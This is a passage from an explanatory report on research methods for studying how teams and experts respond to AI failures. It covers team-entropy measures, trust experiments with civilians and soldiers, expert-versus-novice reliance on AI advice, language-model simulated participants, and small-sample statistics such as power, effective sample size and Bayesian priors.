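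| The last 60 seconds | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Silence throughout | 0 bits |
| 45 seconds of silence, 15 of the lunar crew talking to the orbiter | 0.81 bits |
| 15 seconds each of silence, crew to orbiter, orbiter to mission control, and mission control to crew | 2 bits |

In the second row, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.81. In the third row, each of the four states has a share of 0.25 and contributes 0.5 bits.

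Every second, the computer drops the oldest reading from the window, adds the newest and recalculates the entropy. After a disturbance, the researchers record how long entropy takes to become unusually high, to peak and to return to normal. They interpret these times as the team's first response, its adaptation and its recovery.

The moving window delays these times. Ten seconds after the strike, 50 of the 60 readings in the window still come from before it, so a crew that reacts instantly will appear to react later. The formula also ignores the order of the states and what people say. A crew that cycles through the same four calls in a fixed order has the same entropy as one that makes them in a random order, and a crew arguing about the wrong problem could look much like one solving the right problem.

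#### What the acted runs can show

The researchers compared a run in which the actors responded promptly to the disturbances with one in which they responded late or temporarily ignored them. All three times were shorter in the prompt run, but the script specified how the actors responded in both runs. Yin, Grimm and colleagues (2025), in *Observing resilient performance in space-based teaming mission using digital technologies*, report that the eight participants were members of the research team and describe the runs as engineering tests of the measures.

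Such a test is worth doing, because a measure that couldn't tell the two scripts apart would be useless. But the comparison doesn't show how quickly real crews respond, or whether crews that respond quickly do better. *A Distributed Teaming Testbed for Human-Machine Collaboration in Futuristic Space Missions* (Zahmat Doost, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the testbed, reports that resilient teams recover faster from disruptions, but if this refers to the acted runs, the researchers wrote that difference into the script.

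#### The same measures with real participants

Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (2023), applied the same kind of measure to the simulated drone crews, who were not following a script. They used a 120-second window and data from the experiment with 22 teams and the training experiment with 30.

In the first experiment, entropy was higher during failures than during routine flying, and highest when the AI pilot was at fault. The measure therefore detects disturbances to the team. But high-performing and low-performing teams had similar entropy, so the amount of change in a team's behaviour didn't show whether the change helped.

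The timing was somewhat more informative. When the pilot was at fault, teams whose three times were shorter tended to deal with the target more efficiently. The correlations were about −0.33 for the drone's movements, so the times accounted for about 11% of the variation in efficiency. These correlations are modest, and Grimm and colleagues calculated 192 in that experiment, of which about ten would look significant by chance. When a display failed, however, teams with longer times were slightly more likely to overcome the failure.

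The researchers' definition of "unusually high" may be part of the problem. They set the threshold from each team's entropy during the failure itself, to ensure that every failure would produce all three times. As a result, even a team that never noticed the failure could receive a "recovery time" from ordinary variation in its activity. A threshold based on the team's routine flying would avoid this, but some failures would then produce no times.

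Grimm and colleagues also measured recovery more directly, by subtracting a team's score at the target where the failure occurred from its score at the next target. One team scored 622 during a failure and 935 afterwards, a recovery of 313 points. Another scored 938 and then 974, a recovery of 36. The second team did better at both targets, and its recovery was smaller because the failure had hardly affected it. A team that did badly at both targets would also have a small recovery, so researchers need to look at both scores as well as the difference.

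## Who takes part: experts, students and simulated people

Most participants in these studies don't work in the job being simulated. Students flew the drone in Arizona, and only 12 of the 462 people in the nursing experiment were licensed nurses. Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, and about 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. These limitations are acknowledged in half of the 22 studies.

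The review may overstate how rarely researchers study experts, because most of its studies come from leading human-computer interaction venues. A search of medical journals would probably find more studies with doctors as participants.

Seven of the 22 studies also used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis consider this a weakness because people may behave differently with a real system. Studies that inject failures often have to simulate the AI, but if their participants would never use such a system, they bear little resemblance to real work.

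### Why researchers use students and online workers

Researchers often study students and online participants instead of experts, mainly because experts are harder to recruit. The studies in the review averaged 309 participants each, while Festor and colleagues tested 38 intensive-care doctors. An online platform can supply that many people within days, but a hospital has to spare each doctor from a ward. Soldiers are also hard to recruit, so even research for military purposes often relies on university students.

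Lay participants are the right choice if the public will use the AI. They also make it affordable to compare many versions of a failure, as Esterwood and Robert did with 400 people and five warehouse robots. But if professionals will use the AI, lay participants lack several things that could change the result.

Students may lack the knowledge to spot the AI's error. An intensive-care doctor can see that a recommended dose is extreme, while most students would have to trust the AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a task that anyone can check, such as comparing two serial numbers. Such a task tests whether people bother to check, but not whether they would recognise a bad recommendation from experience.

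Professional liability is another difference between students and experts. Unlike a student who approves the wrong box, a doctor who approves the wrong dose could lose a licence. But such pressure doesn't reliably make people more careful. In *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, Haduong (2025) put people under pressure while they made decisions with AI advice. The pressure sometimes improved their use of the advice, but mostly made it worse.

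Professionals also have habits, such as reading instructions back to a colleague, that might catch an AI's error before anyone suspects one. They have views about the technology too, often from using earlier systems. A nurse who has worked for years with an alarm that goes off constantly may distrust a new AI from the first day.

### Civilians and soldiers with the same faulty drone

In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) ran the same experiment with 64 civilians and 65 military participants. The civilians, aged 18 to 30, came from social media and online recruitment services. The military participants, all men aged 20 to 49, came through the Dutch Ministry of Defence.

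Participants watched first-person videos of someone searching two abandoned houses while a small drone scouted ahead. On the first floor of each house, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle, such as a laser booby trap. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but the searcher came across a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. On the third, it again reported that the way was clear, and participants rated their trust before learning whether it was right.

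The researchers describe the design as 3 × 2 × 2, because it combined three factors:

- **Time (three measurements).** Participants rated their trust in the drone after the correct warning, just after the failure, and after the third piece of advice.
- **Uncertainty (stated or not).** In one house the drone said how certain it was, for example "70% certainty" for the false all-clear. In the other it gave the same advice without a percentage. Every participant saw both versions.
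- **Apology (given or not).** After the failure, half of the participants heard the drone blame a faulty sensor and say that it was sorry. The other half heard nothing.

The trust scores in the table are averages of eight ratings on a six-point scale, for statements such as "The drone provides good advice".

| | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the correct warning | 4.45 | 4.19 |
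| Trust just after the failure | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| Trust at the end | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Average trust with and without stated uncertainty | 3.62 and 3.36 | 3.54 and 3.35 |
| Did stating uncertainty reduce the fall in trust? | Yes | No significant effect |
| Did an apology help trust recover? | Yes (a rise of 0.80, against 0.34 without one) | No significant effect |

The civilians and soldiers both lost a lot of trust after one failure. By the end, the civilians had regained about a third of it and the soldiers about half. Both groups also trusted the drone more when it stated its uncertainty. This seems reasonable, since people who are told the drone is 70% certain know it may be wrong.

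Kox and colleagues conclude that the other two effects appeared only among civilians. Some of the soldiers suggested afterwards that this was because saying "I was wrong" is normal in the military, but saying "I am sorry" is unusual. If so, a designer who tested the drone only on civilians would give it an apology that doesn't work on soldiers.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that the two groups responded differently. Kox and colleagues analysed each group separately, and an effect of about the same size in both groups can be statistically significant in one and narrowly miss significance in the other. The p-values for the effect of stated uncertainty on the fall in trust were 0.04 for civilians and 0.09 for soldiers, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing the difference would require analysing both groups together. Even a clear difference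 might have come from age or sex, since only about half of the civilians were men.

Participants also only watched the searches on video. Kox and colleagues had planned to have them walk through the houses in virtual reality, but pandemic restrictions forced the study online. A soldier who distrusted the drone couldn't make the searcher in the video slow down or check a doorway, so the study measured trust but not reliance. Military training would probably show most in what soldiers do, so the two groups might have behaved quite differently despite giving similar ratings.

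In the military study, soldiers who were more inclined to trust automation in general also trusted the drone more at the start. The correlation was 0.40 when the drone stated its uncertainty and 0.28 when it didn't.

### Experts who give up on an AI partner

An older experiment suggests that experts may reject an AI partner sooner than other people. In the experiment, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2021, 29 people played the card game Hanabi with two computer partners. Hanabi players work together to stack cards in order, but they see only each other's cards and can give only limited hints. One partner had learned the game by reinforcement learning, which means trying moves and repeating those that earn rewards. The other followed rules written by a programmer. Participants didn't know which was which.

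Teams scored about the same with the learned partner as with the rule-based one, but participants strongly preferred the rule-based one. One participant preferred it despite scoring 57 points over three games with the learned partner and only 28 with the rule-based one.

The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced players judged the learned partner more harshly than the other ten did, but both groups rated the rule-following partner about equally. The self-rated experts also gave up on the learned partner more often. Hosea Siu, one of the researchers, found this worrying because the military would give an AI assistant for missile defence to people with decades of experience rather than to trainees.

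This is only weak evidence about how experts respond to failure. The researchers didn't deliberately make the AI fail, and a move that looked like a mistake to a human may have made sense to an AI trained with other AIs. Participants also rated their own expertise, so the "experts" may have been more confident rather than more skilled.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, in which 241 people, mostly from a general pool of volunteers, played Hanabi with two of eight AI partners. They gave some of the learned partners the highest ratings for teamwork, which shows that people don't dislike learned partners as such.

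Participants could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the information available to the AI was enough to show that the card couldn't be played. People seem to react strongly to obvious blunders, and experienced players may recognise more moves as blunders, which might explain why they were harsher in 2021.

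### Newer comparisons of experts and novices

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers did the same task with the same rate of planned AI errors. After a short training module, they read messages in which a tutor praised a student and judged whether the praise was effective. Each participant judged 20 messages without AI and 20 in each of four versions of the task with AI. In each of those four versions, the AI was wrong about four of the 20 messages, none of them among the first five.

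The table compares the round without AI with the simplest AI version, which showed only the AI's answer.

| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy with the AI's answer | 70% | 74% |
| Mistakes when the AI was wrong | 66% | 76% |
| Mistakes on such messages without AI | 52% | 54% |
| Mistakes when the AI was right | 21% | 13% |
| Mistakes on such messages without AI | 25% | 22% |

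Chen and colleagues measure overreliance in the usual way, which counts mistakes that people would have made anyway. The increase in mistakes is a better measure of the AI's influence. Its wrong answers raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points and the online workers' by about 22.

The tutors resisted wrong answers better but also rejected more right ones. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, the online workers were more accurate overall. If each group's error rates on right and wrong answers stayed the same, the tutors would be more accurate only with an AI that was wrong more than about 43% of the time. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though. If following a wrong answer were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the tutors' caution would be worthwhile even with the AI wrong only 20% of the time. That could easily be true of drug doses, though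 it may not be true of praise for a student.

The tutors weren't clearly experts at this task, since they did no better than the online workers without AI. The results may show how people behave when they consider themselves qualified, rather than when they know more. The tutors were also much younger than the online workers, with an average age of 22 compared with 39.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work that found a similar pattern among professionals. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

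*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts judging art with professionals judging dermatology cases. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% in the art task, but only from 51% to 44% in dermatology. When participants started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 67% of the time in art and 85% in dermatology. But when they started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 31% of the time in art and only 10% in dermatology. The dermatology professionals seem to have been more sceptical of all advice, good or bad. According to the paper, though, expertise may not explain the gap, because the tasks differed as well as the people.

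Skill can also help people tell good advice from bad. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), competitive quiz players worked with an AI. They failed to use its help in 3.9% of the cases where it would have benefited them, and it misled them in 1.7%. More skilled players were better at judging when to trust it, and players' trust became more accurate over seven rounds. Repeated practice with immediate feedback probably helped, but many professionals don't get that. For example, a doctor who rejects the dose an AI recommends may never learn whether it would have been better.

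These comparisons suggest that an experiment with lay people will often overestimate how many AI errors professionals would accept and underestimate how much good advice they would reject. None of the comparisons is strong enough to provide a correction factor, so a researcher who finds that students follow 60% of an AI's wrong answers can guess that experts would follow fewer, but can't estimate how many fewer.

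### Language models as participants

Since experts are scarce, researchers have begun to test whether language models can play the participants. In *VIRT-LAB*, Almutairi, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built VirtLab, a system in which a user describes a team and its task in ordinary language, and language models act out the roles on a two-dimensional map. They compared the simulated teams with human teams of three from an earlier experiment, who searched for victims in Minecraft with advice from an AI. One person treated the victims, another carried them to hospital and the third cleared obstacles.

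The researchers ran 20 simulations. They gave the simulated participants the average traits of the real ones, but told them to have high trust in their teammates in half of the runs and low trust in the other half. Afterwards, the simulated participants answered a questionnaire similar to the one the real participants had completed.

*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper on the same system, reports that the simulated participants gave their teams lower ratings on all six aspects of teamwork in the questionnaire. The gaps were largest for coordination and for whether leaders emerged. The ratings were the participants' opinions of their teams, so they don't show that the simulated teams performed worse.

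The simulated conversations also differed from real ones. Levels of joy, sadness, anger and surprise were usually within 3% of the human figures, but the simulated participants expressed more fear and anxiety. They agreed with each other almost five times as often as real people did, and acknowledged each other's messages 99% less often. Either difference could ruin a study of AI failure, because participants who agree with almost everything may go along with an AI's mistake, and researchers can't study whether acknowledging messages helps a team catch a mistake if participants rarely do it.

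The simulated teams hardly needed to communicate. On an easy map, they took an average of 731 steps to rescue all 35 victims when they could talk, and 718 when they couldn't. But without the software's directions from room to room, they rescued only 14. Like Blocks World for Teams, the task requires too little teamwork to show how a team copes with a failing teammate.

VirtLab used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already far from the best available in 2025. Current models might produce more realistic conversations, but a better model wouldn't necessarily solve two other problems. Giving every simulated participant the average traits removes the differences between people, such as between a cautious doctor and a trusting one. And because the researchers set the level of trust themselves, the simulations can't be used to measure how much experts would trust the AI.

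Experts are especially hard to simulate. A model told to act as an intensive-care doctor may know which doses are dangerous, but it can't lose a medical licence and isn't tired from a night shift. It might also miss the same errors as the AI teammate if both are language models. To find out whether it catches errors as often as real doctors do, researchers would have to test real doctors on similar errors. They would then still face the difficulty of recruiting doctors, which was their reason for using the model.

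Simulated participants are more useful for testing the study itself. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a published study's description into a program and runs it with language models. Twelve social scientists each used it on a study they knew well. While converting the studies, the tool flagged 98 points for them to review, such as missing or contradictory details. The scientists found it useful for understanding published methods and trying out new studies, but stressed that simulated results can't replace evidence from people.

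The tool also lets researchers ask a simulated participant a question without keeping the exchange in the participant's memory. Asking real people how much they trust an AI just after it has failed may draw their attention to the failure and change what they do next. Researchers could look for signs of this problem before recruiting anyone by running the scenario with and without the question in the simulated participant's memory. The result would be only a hint, because models may be more or less suggestible than people. Liu and colleagues also note that simulated answers can change with the wording of a prompt or the order of the options.

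The tool shows participants information and asks for responses, so it suits an experiment like the sepsis study better than one in which a crew flies a drone together in real time. A system like VirtLab would suit the drone task better. Researchers could use simulated crews to check that the instructions make sense, that the failure occurs at the right target and that the computer records every message. If a simulated crew can photograph all the targets without the pilot's help, the researchers should fix the task before asking a military crew to spend two days on it.

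## What a small group of experts can show

Experts are scarce, so studies of how they respond to AI failures are usually small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 count in which the median user study at leading human-computer interaction venues had 20 participants. The complaint that "the sample is small" can refer to any of four problems:

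- The estimate may be imprecise.
- The study may have little chance of detecting a real effect, and may exaggerate any effect it does detect.
- The experts who volunteer may differ from those who don't.
- The researchers may have staged too few failures to say anything about other failures.

More participants make an estimate more precise and a real effect easier to detect. But a thousand volunteers from one enthusiastic hospital could be as unrepresentative as twelve, and if they all saw the same wrong dose, the researchers would still learn only how people respond to that one error.

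### When every expert catches the failure

Suppose 12 experts each face the same AI failure once, and all 12 catch it. If each had a probability p of missing it, the chance of all 12 catching it would be (1 − p)¹². Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. The true miss rate could therefore be as high as about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Experts tested, none of whom missed the failure | Highest plausible miss rate |
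|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 38 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If all 12 experts in a study catch an AI's dangerous error, the result is compatible with experts missing anywhere from none to 22 of every 100 such errors. Showing that they miss fewer than one in 100 takes about 300 experts, more than most studies of professionals could recruit.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

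Nuclear researchers have long had to learn from few experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes experiments with 14 licensed crews in a control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Analysts used human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for estimating how likely workers are to fail at a task, to predict how the crews would do. The researchers then compared the predictions with what happened. The crews had no AI teammate, but they had to cope with misleading instruments.

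In one scenario, a pressure-relief valve stayed slightly open after the crew had closed it. The indicator wrongly showed "closed" for seven crews and correctly showed "open" for the other seven. Crews had five minutes to shut a second valve behind it. All seven crews with the wrong reading failed, and all seven with the correct reading succeeded. If the indicator had made no difference and the researchers had assigned the crews at random, a split this clean would occur about once in 1,700 experiments. Fourteen crews were more than enough to detect an effect this large.

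Clearer signs of the leak appeared after the five-minute limit, so the result shows only that crews don't notice it quickly.

The same experiments showed much less about tasks that every crew completed. For a task with no failures in 14 attempts, the researchers' 90% range for the true failure rate ran from 0.01% to 13%. They used a Bayesian calculation, so their upper limit is lower than the 19% that the formula above would give. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018), a review of the Halden work, notes that 14 successes can't distinguish an error rate of one in 100 from one in 100,000. Fourteen successes are likely at either rate, with a chance of 87% at the first and 99.99% at the second.

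The researchers learned more from the successful crews by recording how narrowly they succeeded. In a simulated leak from a burst tube, one of the 14 crews took too long to isolate the damaged steam generator, and four others finished with less than two minutes to spare. A researcher studying AI failures could also record how many seconds the drone crew had left when it called the pilot back.

### Significant effects that are too large

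Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A study that measures twelve people under two conditions, such as an old display and a new one, reaches 80% power only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. A study that compares two separate groups of six needs an effect of at least about 1.8 standard deviations. If the time people take to notice a failure has a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and so does the change in each person's time between displays, people would have to notice failures about 9 seconds faster with the new display in the first design and 18 seconds faster in the second.

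Many studies of people and AI have too few participants to detect effects reliably. *It makes you think* (2025) tested whether critiques of an AI's suggestions made office workers think harder, with 12 people in each condition. It had a 47% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally called large. The effects it observed on its questionnaires were smaller, between 0.45 and 0.49. An 80% chance of detecting a large effect would have required about 26 people per condition, which the researchers considered prohibitively expensive. According to *Meaningful Associations Redux*, the common rule of thumb of 30 people per group gives only a 48% chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.5.

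Statistical power also depends on what researchers measure. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) tested how people worked with an artificial agent. A sample of 25 participants would clearly support the hypothesis only 41% of the time for one of its comparisons. But the follow-up experiment had 90% power for how efficient people found the interaction in the difficult condition.

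A small study may miss a real effect, and when it does find one, it can exaggerate the size, as Gelman and Carlin (2014) explain in *Beyond Power Calculations*. Suppose a new display really improves performance by 0.8 standard deviations, and researchers test it on two groups of six. The groups must differ by about 1.3 standard deviations to reach significance, so any significant result will overstate the benefit by at least 60%.

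| Design | True effect | Chance of a significant result | Average exaggeration when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of six | 0.8 standard deviations | 21% | 2.1 times |
| Twelve people measured twice | 0.5 standard deviations | 32% | 1.7 times |
| Any design with 80% power | – | 80% | 1.12 times |

The figures in the table come from Gelman and Carlin's method. They find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and that below about 10% a significant result may well point in the wrong direction. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes their example of a study with 6% power, where significant results would be 9.7 times too large on average and 24% would have the wrong sign.

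Noise can push a weak effect over the significance threshold in a small study. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains that it is therefore a fallacy to conclude, as researchers sometimes do, that an effect must be strong because a small study detected it. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* demonstrated the problem by repeatedly drawing small samples from a larger set of data on brain damage. In 85% of the 30-person samples that gave a significant result, the estimated effect was above the credible range for its true size.

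Published results show a similar pattern. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive findings. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was expected because the project included only positive findings, and small samples may not explain all of it. Experiments on AI failures may have the same problem. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on AI systems that apologise for their errors, names low statistical power as one of the field's most prominent limitations.

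An exaggerated result can also lead researchers to make the next study too small. If they trust an estimated effect of 1.6 standard deviations, they will calculate that eight people per group are enough to detect it. If the true effect is 0.8, a study of that size will detect it only about a third of the time, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the display doesn't work.

### Repeated trials and teams

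Testing each expert several times adds information, but less than running the same number of trials with different experts. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors stopped 83% of 76 unsafe recommendations. Festor and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 91%, which is correct if the 76 trials were independent. But 38 doctors completed two trials each, and a doctor who distrusts AI is likely to stop both recommendations, so the interval is probably too narrow.

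The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the number of trials each, and ρ is the correlation between one person's trials. If ρ is 0, each trial counts in full. If ρ is 1, each person does the same thing every time, so giving them more trials adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.5, the 76 trials are equivalent to 76 / 1.5, or about 51, independent trials. The interval widens to about 73% to 93%, which still supports the conclusion that doctors stop most glaring errors.

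Ignoring the correlation between one person's results is more misleading when each person does many tasks. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), two groups of ten people used different tools for 12 database tasks, and the same tool came out ahead on 11 of them. Because the same 20 people did every task, a group that happened to include faster workers would probably lead on nearly all of them. A split at least this lopsided is therefore more likely to arise by chance here than in 12 coin tosses, where it would happen less than 1% of the time. The study sensibly treats the task-by-task results as descriptive and bases its conclusions on a model that accounts for who did each task.

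In team studies, the sample size is the number of teams. If the photographer types a warning when the AI drone pilot leaves a target too soon, the navigator can no longer notice the mistake independently. The team either recovers the target or loses it, so 44 students in 22 teams provide 22 results for each failure. The Halden researchers likewise counted their 42 operators as 14 crews.

Counting people instead of teams makes a study look more sensitive than it is. In the drone laboratory's training experiment, ten teams, each with two people, received each kind of training. Two groups of 20 independent people would give 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations, but with two groups of ten teams the effect would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations. Each team also faced three autonomy failures. If a team's results across those failures had a correlation of 0.5, the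 30 failures in each group would provide only as much information as 15 independent ones.

Trust questionnaires are a partial exception, because each team member can answer separately. But teammates have just been through the same mission, so researchers still need to allow for correlation between their answers.

### Which experts volunteer

Festor and colleagues recruited doctors by advertising at one London hospital trust and by convenience sampling (taking whoever is easy to reach). They considered this a reasonable trade-off, given doctors' night shifts and heavy workloads. The proportions of men and women matched those in the specialty nationally, but this doesn't show that the volunteers had typical views about AI. About a fifth of the volunteers had been involved in AI research. Previous experience with AI made no detectable difference to the main results, but only eight doctors had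 such experience, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

Confidence intervals allow for chance in who takes part, but not for a systematic difference between volunteers and everyone else. Suppose that half of a hospital's doctors would volunteer for a study and that they stop 83% of unsafe doses, while the other half would stop only 60%. The true rate for the hospital is then about 72%. Testing 100 times as many volunteers as Festor and colleagues did would narrow the confidence interval to about 82% to 84%, which excludes the true rate.

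The Halden study largely avoided this problem by testing all 14 crews from one plant, but its results may not apply to plants with different training or procedures. Few hospitals could release every intensive-care doctor, but a researcher could test everyone on a few randomly chosen shifts. If some decline, recording their experience and their reasons would give some idea of who is missing.

### Too few failures

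The nuclear crews ran each accident in a straightforward version and a complicated one. In the complicated tube leak, a steam pipe broke first and the radiation readings that normally reveal a leak were missing.

| Task | Crews that failed, straightforward version | Crews that failed, complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
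| Reduce the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The last row shows how much a result can depend on the scenario. If the researchers had run only the straightforward version, they would have seen no failures in ten attempts and calculated that the true failure rate was probably below 26%. In the complicated version, where some measurements were failing, 70% of the crews failed. The 26% limit would have applied only to other crews in the same scenario, and testing more crews in that scenario would not have shown how crews would do in a harder one.

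"Failure" here meant missing the deadline for starting emergency cooling. All seven crews that missed it still started cooling within the next 25 minutes, one of them with only a minute left.

Reusing a few patients across trials also reduces the effective sample size. Festor and colleagues used six patients, so each one accounts for about 13 of the 76 unsafe trials if the researchers spread them evenly. A wrong dose is easier to spot in some patients than in others, which makes different doctors' responses to the same patient more alike. The formula for effective sample size still applies, with patients in place of people. If the goal is to predict what doctors will do with other patients, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same patient would reduce the effective sample from 76 trials to about 35.

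The NRC report also warns against generalising from a few scenarios. The methods for predicting crews' errors did not do equally well on the two accidents, and the researchers expected further differences on other accidents.

### What a small study can establish

One case is enough to refute a claim that experts always notice an AI's failure. If a hospital's safety plan assumes that doctors will catch every dangerous dose, and one experienced doctor approves such a dose, the plan needs another safeguard. The researchers must be sure that the doctor saw the dose, understood the task and wasn't confused by the simulator. They also can't tell from one case how often doctors would approve a dangerous dose.

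Small studies can detect moderate effects if they measure each person under both conditions, because this removes much of the variation between people. An expert who is always quicker than the others can still be a few seconds quicker with a better display. If scores have standard deviation σ under each condition, and people's two scores have correlation r, the standard deviation of the change is σ√(2(1 − r)).

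With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the change is 0.63 times that of the scores themselves. Twelve people then give 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.56σ. Two separate groups would need about 100 people in total to achieve the same power. The correlation therefore makes repeated trials more useful for comparing conditions, although it makes them less useful for estimating an average.

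The drawback of this design is that people learn from the first condition, so researchers need two different failures of similar difficulty and must vary the order. Participants can be surprised only once, so a study of surprise may have to use separate groups.

Studying only a few crews also lets researchers examine each case closely. At Halden, operators wore head-mounted cameras and gave interviews after each scenario. People with control-room experience then reviewed the recordings and wrote an account of what each crew did and why. Bye reports that these "crew stories" showed where crews missed information or found that the written procedure didn't fit the situation. In the complicated tube leak, most of the successful crews worked out the problem from a rising water level instead of following the procedure's usual route.

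To study AI failures, researchers could ask experts to think aloud while they work. Two doctors might approve the same wrong dose, one because they misread the units and the other because they noticed the dose was odd but assumed the AI had information they lacked. Clearer labelling might help the first doctor but not the second. Thinking aloud can change how people work, so if the study measures speed or attention, it is safer to interview the experts afterwards while they watch a recording of their work.

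Such accounts are better at showing how an error happened than at isolating its cause. Bye writes that the Halden team had expected to find the causes easily, but that poor procedures, faulty instruments and gaps in training often combined. To learn whether better training would have prevented an error, researchers would have to change the training and keep everything else the same.

Two participants can be enough to test a simulator when the test doesn't require an error rate. *Evaluation of a Basic Principle SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research* describes one such test, in which researchers ran a trial with two former control-room operators to check whether a simulator of small reactors suited their planned experiments.

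### Getting more from few experts

Improving measurement is sometimes a cheaper way to raise statistical power than recruiting more people. Faridani (2024), in *Testing for Underpowered Literatures*, estimates that doubling the samples of randomised trials in economics journals would raise their power by only 7.2 percentage points on average, and recommends that funders consider better measurement. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* explains that unreliable measures make differences between groups look smaller than they are. However, adding people can help much more when a study has only a dozen participants. Doubling two groups of six would raise the power to detect a large effect from about 21% to 47%.

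#### Pooling across sites

Hospitals or power plants can combine their data if they agree to use the same scenario and measures. If ten hospitals each tested 12 doctors, and results from doctors at the same hospital had a correlation of 0.05, the 120 doctors would provide about as much information as 77 independent doctors. The study would also show whether results differ between hospitals, which a study of 120 doctors at one hospital could not.

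Nuclear regulators and researchers have gone further by collecting data from crews' routine training. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a US system for this and a Korean one with 45,000 rows of data. The operator of the South Texas Project plant has used the US system since 2013, according to NRC's *Want to Improve Simulator Training?*. But crews' performance depends on circumstances such as workload, and the US system distinguishes 60,000 to 3 million combinations of them, depending on the kind of task. Most combinations will have little or no data, so analysts have to decide which situations are similar enough to group together.

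A shared database of AI failures would have the same difficulty. In addition, an AI teammate may receive a major update before the hospitals have finished collecting data. Nuclear plants mostly avoid this second problem because reactors and their procedures change slowly.

Running a small study twice is a more modest option. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) did this with two independent groups and relied only on trends that appeared in both. This guards against some flukes, but two runs point in the same direction half the time even when there is no effect.

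#### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model combines new data with a prior, which is an estimate of what was likely before the study. Kim and colleagues give a simple version for error rates:

new estimate = (prior rate × prior weight + failures observed) / (prior weight + attempts observed)

The prior weight is how many observations the earlier knowledge counts for. The table shows the formula's results when all 12 experts have caught a failure.

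| Miss rate expected beforehand | Weight of that expectation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 observation | 0.8% |
| 10% | 20 observations | 6.3% |
| 30% | 20 observations | 18.8% |

The data are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the prior. A sample of 12 experts is too small to avoid this, so researchers should state their prior, justify it and show how the answer changes with other reasonable priors.

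Bayesian models can also correct exaggerated effects by pulling implausibly large estimates towards zero. But *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen prior can leave the exaggeration in place or make it worse. A prior taken from small published studies might do this, because the effects they report are likely to be too large already.

#### Single-case designs

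In a single-case design, researchers measure one expert many times and change something partway through. For example, a radiologist might work with an AI for 30 sessions, and at some point the AI starts to show how certain it is. The researchers randomly choose the starting session from 20 possibilities, and register the plan and analysis before they begin. If the radiologist's improvement in catching errors is larger when measured from the real starting session than from any of the other 19, the probability of this happening by chance is one in 20. If the same happens with three radiologists whose starting sessions were chosen separately, the probability is one in 8,000.

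This design can give strong evidence that the change helped those three people, but it doesn't show that the change would help most radiologists. Thirty sessions also take up a lot of an expert's time. Because the design needs frequent failures to measure, it is better suited to studying how practised users respond to failures than how people react to one they didn't expect.

#### More scenarios per person

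Showing each expert more AI failures is often the easiest way to collect more data, but the benefit depends on how consistently each expert responds. The table shows the effective sample size for 12 experts.

| Failures per expert | Total trials | Worth, if the correlation is 0.1 | Worth, if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 | 16 |
| 5 | 60 | 43 | 20 |
| 10 | 120 | 63 | 22 |
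| 50 | 600 | 102 | 24 |

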